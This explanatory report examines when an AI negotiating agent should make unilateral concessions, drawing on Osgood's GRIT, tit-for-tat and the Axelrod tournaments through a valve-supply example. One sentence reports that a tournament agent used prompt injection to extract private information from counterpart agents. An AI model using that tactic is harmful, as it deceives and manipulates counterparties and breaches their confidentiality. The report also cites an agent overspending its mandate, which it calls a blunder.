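# When an AI Agent Should Make Unilateral Conciliatory Moves Toward an Unaligned Counterpart

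## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent that negotiates on someone's behalf can give something up before the other side has promised anything in return. Whether to do so is an old question for people and governments, and it now applies to software as well. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2022 Walmart began using Pactum's automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have negotiated individually. According to a trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Maersk and Vodafone now also run such agents at scale, and the terms the agents reach are binding.

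Suppose that one such agent is buying valves for a manufacturer, on a contract worth $2 million a year. It wants a 4% price cut, and the supplier wants payment within 30 days instead of 60. For several exchanges, each side has only restated its position. The agent could now offer to have its client pay within 45 days and ask for nothing in return. At 6% interest, paying 15 days sooner would cost the client about $5,000 a year, while the price cut would save $80,000. The money is well spent if the supplier responds by moving on price, but the supplier may accept the offer and keep asking for 30 days. The client would then have lost $5,000, and the supplier would have learned that it can get concessions by waiting.

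The 45-day offer is a conciliatory move, meaning an act that benefits the counterpart, or lowers a threat to it, at some loss or risk to whoever makes it. Here the agent makes the move but the client bears the loss or risk, so the agent needs a mandate. Agents sometimes exceed their mandates. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. That was a blunder, and this report does not defend it.

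A move is unilateral if the agent makes it without a prior agreement that the other side will give anything in return, though the agent usually hopes for a return. The supplier is an unaligned counterpart, meaning a person, organisation or AI agent whose goals differ from the agent's and whose willingness to cooperate is unknown. An unaligned counterpart need not be hostile. A sales agent that wants the highest margin it can get is unaligned with the buyer in this sense, even if it does exactly what its own employer wants.

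Reciprocation is a concession that the counterpart makes because of the agent's concession. The cause is easy to misjudge, since a supplier that cuts its price a week after the agent concedes may have been trying to fill its order book before the quarter closed. Exploitation is taking the benefit and returning nothing, or demanding more. A gap in ability may be enough to cause it, even without malice. Stanford HAI reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

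### Conditional offers, kind words and surrender

Many negotiators would tell the valve buyer to offer 45 days only if the supplier takes 2% off. If the supplier refuses, the client has lost nothing. Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School recommends this "contingent concession" for dealing with a counterpart who seems completely self-interested, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation. A unilateral concession lacks that protection by design. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay on Cold War disarmament proposals, the sociologist Horowitz counted an initiative as genuine only if no demand for a matching step came before or after it, though it could invite one. A deadlock often consists of conditional offers that neither side believes or likes, and one more adds little. A unilateral concession gives up bargaining power, but it at least shows that the giver will accept a loss.

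An agent can use warm language without making a concession. Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth as being friendly, sympathetic or sociable and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. They ran a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations between agents that members of the public had designed by writing prompts, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and had another model score each prompt for warmth. Warm agents reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, where the sides could trade one item against another, this left them with more points overall. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less. The warm prompts may therefore have led agents to make concessions as well, and the tournament doesn't show how a friendly agent that never conceded would have done. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, by Walsh,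 describes the later published paper, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, and reports that warmth alone was not enough and that agents also had to press their own interests.

Charles Osgood, the American psychologist who did most to develop the idea of unilateral initiatives, thought talk was a poor substitute for action between enemies. He told a Harvard audience that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them, according to the student newspaper's report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He also wanted the deed to be one the other side could copy.

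Surrender differs from a conciliatory move mainly in size. Horowitz distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, the total and rapid dismantling of one side's arsenal whatever the opponent does. People who favoured disarmament also expected the other side to follow, so the hope of a return does not separate the two. The difference is that a limited step leaves its maker with more to give or withhold. The valve buyer that moves to 45 days can stay there, but if it accepts 30 days and the old price, it has nothing left to trade. Some practical advice treats the two alike. The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns that an unreciprocated concession, like folding completely, signals weakness and can invite others to take advantage later. Whether counterparts read a small concession that way is a question of fact, and much of the disagreement about first moves depends on the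 answer.

### Three types of counterpart

A reciprocator answers cooperation with cooperation. Its motive may be fairness, habit or a rule in its code.

An opportunist takes what it safely can. It will accept the 45 days and give nothing in return if it expects no consequences, but it will cooperate if it expects exploitation to leave it worse off. The agent's own conduct therefore partly determines how an opportunist behaves.

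A hardliner prefers conflict even to mutual cooperation. For example, a supplier that wants out of its contract might welcome a breakdown. Mitchell (1990), who studied attempts at conciliation between Britain and Argentina, noted that a target firmly committed to continuing a conflict may ignore a gesture. Nothing short of surrender will satisfy a hardliner, so the sensible course is usually to leave or defend oneself.

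In a deadlock, a reciprocator, an opportunist and a hardliner all look the same from outside, since each restates its position and waits. A concession can reveal a reciprocator, but an opportunist and a hardliner may both respond with silence.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the valve contract, a side cooperates if it concedes something in a given round and defects if it concedes nothing. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the supplier's second.

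| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. If the supplier cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agent therefore does better by defecting in both cases. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would give them an average of 2.5 each per round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

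These payoffs describe an opportunist exactly. A hardliner would rank the 1, 1 cell above the 3, 3 cell.

Letting one side move first does not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but neither will work first because neither trusts the other to repay the labour, so both lose their harvests.

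Repetition helps cooperation, since a player can reward or punish what the other did before. But there is a well-known argument for defecting in every round if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Since that outcome is already settled, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The argument works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a slight chance that the other player won't always defect can make cooperation rational.

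### When a first move breaks even

Suppose both sides have been defecting and n rounds remain. They choose simultaneously in each round. With probability p, the supplier copies whatever the agent did in the previous round; otherwise, it defects to the end.

The agent cooperates in round one. Even a copier defects in that round, because it is copying the agent's earlier defection, so the agent gets S. A copier cooperates in round two, but the agent has to choose its own second move before seeing this. It therefore has to cooperate twice before it learns whether its counterpart reciprocates.

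If the supplier is a copier, the two then cooperate for all the remaining rounds. Compared with staying in deadlock, the agent loses P − S once and gains R − P in each of the other n − 1 rounds. If the supplier is not a copier, the agent loses P − S twice, notices, and goes back to defecting. Trying pays if

p[(n − 1)(R − P) − (P − S)] ≥ (1 − p) · 2(P − S).

With the payoffs above, this simplifies to p ≥ 2/(2n − 1). With ten rounds left, the possible gain is 17 points and the possible loss is 2, so the agent should try if it puts the chance of a copier at 2/19 or more, about 10.5%. The threshold is about 5% with twenty rounds left, 22% with five, and 67% with two.

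(An agent could also cooperate once and defect in round two. Against a copier it would then collect 5 points just as the copier came round, and would have to start over. On these payoffs the threshold for that plan is lower, about 6% for ten rounds. But the plan relies on exploiting a counterpart at the moment it reciprocates, and works only if the counterpart copies mechanically and holds no grudge.)

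p can be higher than the share of well-meaning suppliers, because some opportunists will also copy if they expect to lose future business by cheating. If the agent would never cooperate again after one betrayal, an opportunist with these payoffs does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

A threshold of 10.5% is a strong case for going first with small steps in a long relationship, but the model leaves out several factors that can greatly raise the threshold.

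One is noise, since conciliatory gestures can be missed or misinterpreted, as Mitchell found, even when they are meant only to show a willingness to talk. Malhotra similarly advises negotiators to label their concessions and not to assume that actions speak for themselves, in the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Four Strategies for Making Concessions in Negotiation*. If a copier misses the agent's opening half the time, the required p doubles to 21%.

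A counterpart can also pretend to cooperate. Suppose the supplier answers the agent's first concession with one of its own, then defects in round three. The agent gets 0, 3 and 0 points, the same total as in three rounds of deadlock. The pretense therefore does no harm if every round has the same stakes. But stakes tend to rise with trust. If round three is worth ten times as much as each of the others, the agent still gets 3 points, while it would have got 12 in deadlock.

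Large, irreversible losses raise the threshold sharply. Changing S from 0 to −10 raises the ten-round threshold from 10.5% to 76%. At S = −17, even an agent certain to face a copier only just recovers its opening loss, and below that no value of p is high enough. Some concessions that look minor can cause such losses. For example, an agent that reveals the highest price its client would pay cannot take the information back, and the supplier can use it in every later round. Language models face this risk in practice. Walsh reports that one of the tournament's most successful agents at claiming value used prompt injection (planting instructions in its messages) to get counterparts to disclose private information.

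The valve buyer may also have another supplier to turn to. If that supplier offers a deal worth 2 points a round, the agent's alternative to an opening is worth 2 points instead of the 1 point from deadlock, and an opening to the present supplier is worthwhile only if p is at least about 36%. A company may also run the same agent in thousands of talks at once. Suppliers can then learn its habits and start to see each concession as its usual behavior.

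### Four views of the first move

Osgood's 1962 answer was GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction), a plan in which one side announces and takes small unilateral steps, then larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Under GRIT, the valve buyer should offer the 45 days, explain why, and offer more if the supplier reciprocates. Defenders of tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the counterpart's last move, emphasize matching the supplier from then on, with some forgiveness for lapses. Others would have the agent hold firm, arguing that a supplier who receives a concession without giving one learns to wait for the next.

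The remaining view is that a gesture should either show whether the sender is trustworthy or bind someone to an action. A costly signal is an act that reveals the sender's type because other types would lose too much by imitating it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that such signals can reassure if trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. By that standard, the 45-day offer is weak evidence of trustworthiness, since an entirely selfish buyer would also spend $5,000 for a fair chance at $80,000. If the agent cannot afford a more convincing signal, it can seek a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does.

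People who hold these views disagree about facts more than about values. They differ on how many counterparts reciprocate and whether the rest see a small concession as goodwill or as weakness. They also differ on how much a step that gives up little can reveal, and whether the two sides have any way to make promises binding.

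## The case for moving first in small, announced steps

Charles Osgood began by observing that the arms race was already a series of unilateral moves. Each superpower built missiles without asking for the other's agreement, and the other responded. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard student group concerned with disarmament, that each Cold War move produced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image", according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*. He found this hopeful because two governments so quick to copy each other's threats might also copy a peaceful act.

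In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) explained GRIT by comparing it to deliberate escalation, in which one side acts without an agreement, its step pushes the opponent into a more aggressive one, and the steps gradually grow until someone wins, loses or destroys everyone. GRIT has the same structure, but each step lowers tension. Osgood called it "an arms race in reverse" in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes. Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, a survey of negotiation methods, describes mutual trust as an expected result of GRIT, not a prerequisite.

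### The enemy image

In Osgood's account of hostility, a preference for consistency, which he called "psycho-logic", governs how nations see each other. The same preference makes people produce "Tom is tall and strong" faster than "Tom is tall but weak", because tall and strong fit together. People who see their own side as kind and fair conclude that the other side must be cruel and unfair. They then judge an act by who commits it. Stationing troops in a friendly country on the enemy's border seems acceptable when our side does it and outrageous when theirs does. In the 1960s many Americans could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a Communist trick.

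An ordinary offer will therefore achieve little. When people believe a government is wicked, a generous proposal from it contradicts that belief, and the easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to look for a trick. Fear makes this worse because people under stress fall back on their most habitual responses, so they are least able to find a new way out of a conflict when they most need one.

Osgood's remedy was a series of friendly acts. An opponent can explain away one, but needs a new excuse for each further act, and Osgood expected the pressure to build like "the steady pounding on a nail". He also counted on world opinion, because everyone else would see the opponent ignore a public invitation. And he thought nothing softened an opponent as much as voluntarily reciprocating. If he was right, even a token response matters more than its size suggests.

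Osgood gave the Tocsin meeting a modest example in 1961. The Soviet Union had settled a dispute over an RB-47, an American reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. Osgood said the "editorial images" of both countries changed markedly afterwards. But newspaper editorials are weak evidence of what a general staff believes, and the tone might have improved simply because Kennedy had just taken office.

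### The ten rules

By 1983 Osgood had ten rules for making such moves, four of which protect the side that goes first. First, it must keep enough nuclear forces to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Osgood saw these forces as a secure base from which to take limited risks, and wanted no more of them than deterrence required. Second, it must be able to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response on a similar scale. Third, its next step can be larger and riskier if the opponent reciprocates, but should otherwise stay about the same size. Fourth, it must vary where it makes concessions, because a government that keeps conceding over submarines, or in Europe, will become weak there. Osgood added that repeated pressure in one area can feel threatening, since it limits how the opponent can respond.

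Three more rules are meant to draw a response. The initiator must convey a sincere intention to reduce tension, which rules out alternating promises with threats, because Osgood believed that each destroyed the credibility of the other. It has to signal the change of policy clearly at the outset, then control its own forces and officials tightly enough that nobody contradicts it. It should also announce each step in advance and describe it as part of the policy, so that the opponent isn't startled and doesn't have to guess the motive. The first step has to be small, since a large, sudden concession could look like a loss of nerve and encourage aggression. Finally, each announcement should invite a response without specifying one, because a precise request sounds like a demand, which implies a threat. Osgood would accept any form of reciprocation that had the same purpose.

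Following the last three rules shows that the initiative is genuine. The initiator carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. It can do so because it judged the step safe before announcing it. It keeps taking new steps for a considerable period even if the opponent doesn't respond. It also chooses steps that are unambiguous and that the opponent can check. At the Tocsin meeting, Osgood suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

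Clinton St. Quarterly quotes six rules from the 1962 book, and five of them also appear in the later list of ten. The missing rule was that the opponent should be unable to predict the field, place or time of an initiative before its announcement. It should have been kept, because an opponent who can foresee the next concession has a reason to wait for it.

The later list gives the initiator's safety more prominence. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, argues that GRIT could help the United States and Russia return to arms control. He finds that Osgood's 1980 article, which set out ten criteria, puts much more emphasis than Osgood's book on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. The idea was older, since Wagner's summary of Osgood's 1966 writing already includes a strong military capability and firm resistance to force. Mostly the order and emphasis changed, and the 1983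 list puts two rules about retaliation before anything about goodwill. Osgood knew that the rule about persisting without an answer raised "the hackles of most military men", and he probably meant the safeguards partly for them.

### Silence and exploitation

That rule is also the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Under GRIT, a government keeps making concessions when it gets nothing back, but it also resists an opponent who takes advantage. These conflict because an opponent who keeps accepting concessions and gives nothing back is surely taking advantage.

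Osgood proposed responding differently to inaction and aggression. If the opponent does nothing, the initiator takes another step of about the same size. If the opponent tries to change the status quo by force, the initiator, in Wagner's summary, resists firmly enough to restore it and rewards any later move to reduce tension. In his 1962 book, Osgood called for continuing the initiatives even when events elsewhere raised tension. Varying the initiatives makes this practical, since a government can stand firm in Berlin while it goes ahead with a scientific exchange. The initiator can tolerate silence because no single step is large enough for the opponent to gain much by accepting it without reciprocating.

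This reconciles the two rules logically, but resistance and threat are hard to separate in practice. By Osgood's own theory, an opponent with a strong enemy image will tend to see even measured resistance as proof that the friendly acts were a trick. Limiting resistance to restoring the status quo and explaining beforehand what would trigger resistance both reduce that danger but don't remove it.

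Osgood wrote that the relative risk stays roughly constant throughout the process. That may be true of each step, but the other difficulty is that the losses from unanswered steps add up.

### The rules applied to the valve contract

The valve buyer's agent could follow the procedure below. It is an illustration: Osgood wrote for governments, and the figures are invented.

1. Before the agent makes any move, the client sets a limit of $20,000 a year on unreturned concessions. It also lists what the agent may never give away, such as the client's highest price and its freedom to buy elsewhere. These play the part of the retaliatory forces.
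2. The agent tells the supplier that from the first of next month its client will pay within 45 days instead of 60. It says that this is the first of several steps to get the talks moving, and that it would welcome any step in return, on price or anything else.
3. The client pays within 45 days from that date, even if the supplier has not replied. The supplier can check this in its own bank account.
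4. After a month, the agent looks for any concession from the supplier, including ones it did not have in mind, such as faster delivery or a longer warranty.
5. If it finds one, it announces a larger step, perhaps a guaranteed minimum order.
6. If the supplier has done nothing, the agent announces another step that costs about $5,000 a year, in a different area. It might order in larger batches, which saves the supplier set-up time and costs the client some storage.
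7. If the supplier tries to exploit the opening, say by adding a 0.25% surcharge worth $5,000 a year, the agent refuses to pay it. If the supplier insists, the agent withdraws a concession of equal value, explains why, and says that it will restore the concession when the surcharge goes. It still carries out any other step it has announced.
8. When the $20,000 is spent, the agent makes no new concessions until the supplier makes one.

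The last instruction is an addition to Osgood's proposal, which called for initiatives over "a considerable period" and gave no number of steps after which to stop. The right number depends on whether pressure on the counterpart actually builds up.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the supplier is responsive, meaning that it might eventually answer a concession, which an unresponsive supplier never will. Each step costs $5,000 and an answer is worth the $80,000 price cut, so a step pays for itself if it has at least a 6.25% chance of getting an answer. The table gives that chance for each step if the supplier hasn't answered any earlier ones. In the middle column, a responsive supplier has a 30% chance of answering each step. In the right-hand column, pressure builds as Osgood expected, so a responsive supplier's chance of answering is 10% for the first step, 20% for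 the second, and so on.

| Step | Steady 30% chance | Chance rising from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 3.2% | 4.0% |

If the chance of success is steady, each silence makes a response look less likely and the agent should stop after four steps, which gives the $20,000 limit. If pressure builds with each step, a run of six is worth about $14,000 more than it costs on average, but an agent that judged each step separately would never take the first. An agent that gave up after two silences would stop just before the two most promising steps. Osgood's persistence therefore makes sense if he was right that pressure builds, and much less sense otherwise. Even if he was right, a seventh step is not worth taking on these numbers.

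Researchers have tried GRIT mostly in the psychological laboratory, as Osgood acknowledged. Outside the laboratory, he found only isolated moves, apart from the initiatives Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged in 1963.

### Is the image really the problem?

GRIT can remove a conflict only to the extent that misperception causes it. Horowitz objected in 1965 that the Cold War was a matter of national interests, and that people who considered unilateral initiatives safe were treating fear as the only danger. American arms workers also depended on the conflict for their jobs, and Horowitz expected peace initiatives to frighten them. He also accused the strategy's supporters of assuming that altruism is as strong a motive as self-interest.

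The charge that Osgood relies on the opponent's altruism does not fit him well, since he begins with two rules about retaliation. The objection about interests is stronger. The valve supplier may have no hostile image of the buyer and simply prefer $80,000 to goodwill. A concession then has no such image to change, and it helps only if the supplier expects something further from reciprocating. There is also no pressure from world opinion, because nobody outside the two companies is watching. The agent could send its announcements to the supplier's managers, but that is a much smaller audience than Osgood had in mind.

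Even where an enemy image exists, friendly acts may not wear it down. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behavior to Soviet weakness. Someone who reasons that way can watch a long series of conciliatory acts and conclude only that pressure is working. Osgood's safeguards partly address this problem, because a government that visibly keeps its strength and announces a deliberate policy is harder to mistake for a desperate one. But small steps from a position of safety are easy to fake, which is the main objection from those who favor costly signals.

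The initiator also has an enemy image of its opponent, and Osgood's rules address this less than his theory suggests they should. To decide whether to enlarge the next step, a government must judge whether the opponent's response was genuine and large enough, and psycho-logic distorts that judgment. The government could dismiss a real concession as a trick and keep its own steps small, which the opponent would take as proof of insincerity. Accepting reciprocation in any form helps somewhat, and so would deciding in advance which responses will count.

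GRIT could also make a settlement less likely by lowering tension. Wagner points to the theory that enemies negotiate when a stalemate hurts both of them, and notes that easing tension may make the stalemate more bearable. A supplier that already has its money after 45 days has less reason to discuss price. Osgood thought initiatives and formal talks helped each other, and he may be right where fear keeps the parties from negotiating. Where they are already talking but stuck, as in the valve case, Wagner's worry seems more serious.

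Bidgood cites Wheeler's (2018) objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who reciprocates on minor issues will stay trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation to cheat rise. Since each response is met with a larger step, an opportunist has a reason to feign cooperation. GRIT's rules about retaliation limit how much a government can lose this way. The valve buyer can get equivalent protection by capping the size of every step, however well the earlier ones have gone.

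## The case for matching the other side and forgiving lapses

Under GRIT, a government keeps making concessions even when the other side doesn't respond for a long time, whereas under tit-for-tat it stops after one unanswered concession. The best-known evidence for tit-for-tat comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament. Fourteen researchers each submitted a program, which played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were those in the valve table, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200 each. The program with the highest total won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came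 first with an average of 504 per match. Axelrod then published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament, without revealing how long the matches would be. Tit-for-tat won again, ahead of 62 other programs.

Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only after the other side has, so it can at best draw a match. It won because it scored highly in its draws and lost its other matches by small margins. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first. They scored about 600 against each other, so their ranking depended on how they did against the rest. Against one program that sometimes defected, tit-for-tat earned 597 points, while a nice program that never forgave a defection earned 207, according to the scores that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Axelrod concluded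 that a good rule should be nice, retaliate promptly, forgive, and be simple enough for the other side to understand.

### What one misread move does

Every move in those tournaments arrived as its player intended. Suppose instead that the valve buyer and the supplier both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating for months. One month the supplier speeds up a delivery, but the notice gets lost and the buyer's agent records no concession. The next month the agent withholds its own concession, while the supplier, which saw only cooperation, makes one. The month after that, the agent concedes and the supplier retaliates. They keep alternating, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

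A second error may repair the damage or make it worse. If it makes one side defect in a month when that side was due to cooperate, both sides defect, and each then copies the other's defection. Neither will cooperate again until another error makes one of them look cooperative.

If cooperation and defection are equally likely to go wrong, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table, so their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. The long-run average is the same whether one move in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand, though the decline takes much longer when errors are rare. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, pointed out this weakness and proposed adding some unconditional generosity.

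*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) tested the point with a computer tournament that included noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The programs that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the counterpart cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the counterpart defects. Because it reacts only to the counterpart's last move, a counterpart that wants the highest long-run score only has to compare always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between the two. Always cooperating earns R = 3 a round, so g is safe as long as neither of the other plans earns more.

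A permanent defector earns T when the generous player forgives it and P when it doesn't. Its average is gT + (1 − g)P, which is 1 + 4g with the usual payoffs. This is no more than R if

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

An alternator does better. When it defects, it earns T, because it cooperated in the round before and the generous player is still cooperating. It gains T − R over steady cooperation. In the next round it cooperates, and with probability 1 − g it meets retaliation and gets S instead of R. Alternating therefore doesn't pay if T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), or

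g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the lower of the two bounds, so an agent facing these payoffs can forgive up to a third of defections. At that rate, a counterpart that always defects earns about 2.33 a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. One that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns the same 3 as a steady cooperator, which is a reason to forgive slightly less than a third.

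Each act of forgiveness is a small unilateral concession to a counterpart that has just defected. With g at one third, an agent facing a permanent defector earns 0.67 points a round instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. But forgiveness also ends accidental feuds. After a single mistake between two generous players, there are two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. If 1% of moves go wrong, such a pair averages about 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two strict players.

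Nowak and Sigmund reached the same figure by simulation in 1992. They started with 100 strategies, 99 drawn at random and one, a near copy of tit-for-tat, added by hand, and let the higher-scoring ones spread. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015) describe what happened in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*. At first, strategies close to permanent defection nearly took over. Then the near copy of tit-for-tat spread and displaced them. Much later, a more generous strategy, the one closest to perfect loyalty with g = 1/3, replaced it and drove out all the others.

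The ceiling is also lower when the relationship might end before retaliation comes. It falls to about 26% if each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and to zero if that chance is one in three.

In a real negotiation, the agent has to work out the ceiling from the counterpart's payoffs, because the ceiling depends on the counterpart's temptation to defect. Suppose the valve supplier borrows at 12%, so getting its money 15 days sooner is worth about $10,000 a year to it, and it could return the favour with faster deliveries at a cost of $4,000. When each side pays a cost to benefit the other, both bounds equal one minus the counterpart's cost divided by its benefit, which is 60% here. If the supplier borrows at 6%, early payment is worth only $5,000 to it and the ceiling falls to 20%. An agent that assumed 12% when the true rate was 6% could forgive three times as often as it should.

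By the same arithmetic, the 45-day offer alone will not secure the price cut. An opportunist will not give up $80,000 a year to keep a $10,000 benefit, however strictly the agent matches. Matching can sustain a series of modest concessions, each worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. To get 4% off the price by matching, the agent would have to put something much larger at stake, such as the volume of future orders.

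### How people handle noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move but saw only the result of their partner's, so they couldn't tell a betrayal from an accident.

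The researchers compared each player's choices in the last four matches with 20 possible strategies and estimated how common each strategy was. They then calculated what a strategy would earn on average against that mix of opponents. "Tit-for-two-tats" in the table defects only after the other player defects twice in a row.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Cooperative moves | Return to cooperation after retaliating | Points: always defect | Points: tit-for-tat | Points: tit-for-two-tats |
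|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 15% | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 49% | 18% | 8.53 | 8.71 | 8.69 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 33% | 11.33 | 14.64 | 14.65 |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 21.04 | 29.01 | 29.67 |

In the three more rewarding versions of the game, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time. Noise was a large part of the reason. At the highest benefit, the share was 66% when the computer reversed one move in eight and 77% when it reversed one in sixteen, but only 42% when it reversed none. Many players wrote afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident. Kindness seems to have mattered less. Fudenberg and colleagues found that players who gave more when dividing money with a stranger in a separate game were no more lenient. An opportunist may therefore also forgive if it expects to benefit.

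The payoffs support patience less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Tit-for-two-tats beat strict tit-for-tat by about 2% at the highest benefit and by almost nothing at the two middle levels. Matches of eight rounds may be too short for long feuds to do much harm. The serious mistakes were to defect throughout or to stop cooperating forever after one defection, which earned 23.99 points at the highest benefit.

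When the benefit of cooperation was lowest, constant defection was the best policy and patience was one of the worst. A player who gives up one point can hope to get back 1.5 from a partner who matches. But the game continues only seven times in eight, and the reversals weaken the partner's response by a quarter, so the expected return is roughly 0.98, less than the point given up. Even strict matching can't make cooperation worthwhile in that case. An agent should therefore check what an exchange is worth to both sides before deciding how forgiving to be.

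A counterpart can also learn to exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating defection and cooperation. With the valve payoffs and no noise, the alternator would never face retaliation and would average 4 points a round. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this because it forgives at random. At the two highest benefit levels in the experiment, a player who defected first and was patient from then on would have done better than anyone else, but by less than 1%, and nobody appears to have tried it.

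Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

### Where matching parts from GRIT

GRIT and tit-for-tat both begin with a concession, but they respond differently to silence. Over ten rounds of silence, an agent following GRIT would make ten concessions, one following strict tit-for-tat would make only the first, and one following generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 would make four on average. The prisoner's dilemma can't represent Osgood's distinction between silence and aggression, because both count as defection.

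Much of the difference comes from where each approach starts. Axelrod's programs had no history with each other, while Osgood was writing for enemies who had been at odds for fifteen years. Generous tit-for-tat is good at maintaining cooperation but slow to create it. If an agent with g = 1/3 is deadlocked with a supplier that strictly copies, they will need eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, because the agent has to forgive and then, usually, forgive again before it sees the supplier's response. An agent that planned to cooperate twice in a row would reach it in the second round. Osgood's planned persistence therefore works better in a deadlock, at least for the first two steps.

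GRIT and tit-for-tat also differ on announcements, which only GRIT requires. An agent can partly combine the two approaches. The ceiling on g holds even if the counterpart knows the rule, so the agent loses nothing by telling the supplier that it will match concessions and overlook some lapses. Explaining each concession when it is made would also reduce the misreadings that cause feuds. But the agent should not reveal which lapse it will overlook next, since the supplier could then defect that month.

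### Who else is playing

Tit-for-tat's record depends heavily on its opponents. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who entered the winning program) and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to run new contests. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and the group winners met in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, and another nice program won 30%. When they matched only the eight nice programs against each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

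The second tournament's result has held up better. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving 1980s code. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate version with ways to escape from alternating retaliation and mutual defection won 31%. But when the paper added newer strategies, it found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

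Defenders of tit-for-tat can give up the claim that it is the best rule and keep most of their advice. Nice programs won 99.7% of the regrouped contests, and Knight and colleagues again found that successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. The best form of forgiveness depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat works very well among players that have not adapted to noise, but among players that have, they favoured a "contrite" version, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes without hitting back. An agent that knows it paid an invoice late by accident can follow that rule without guessing at anyone's motives.

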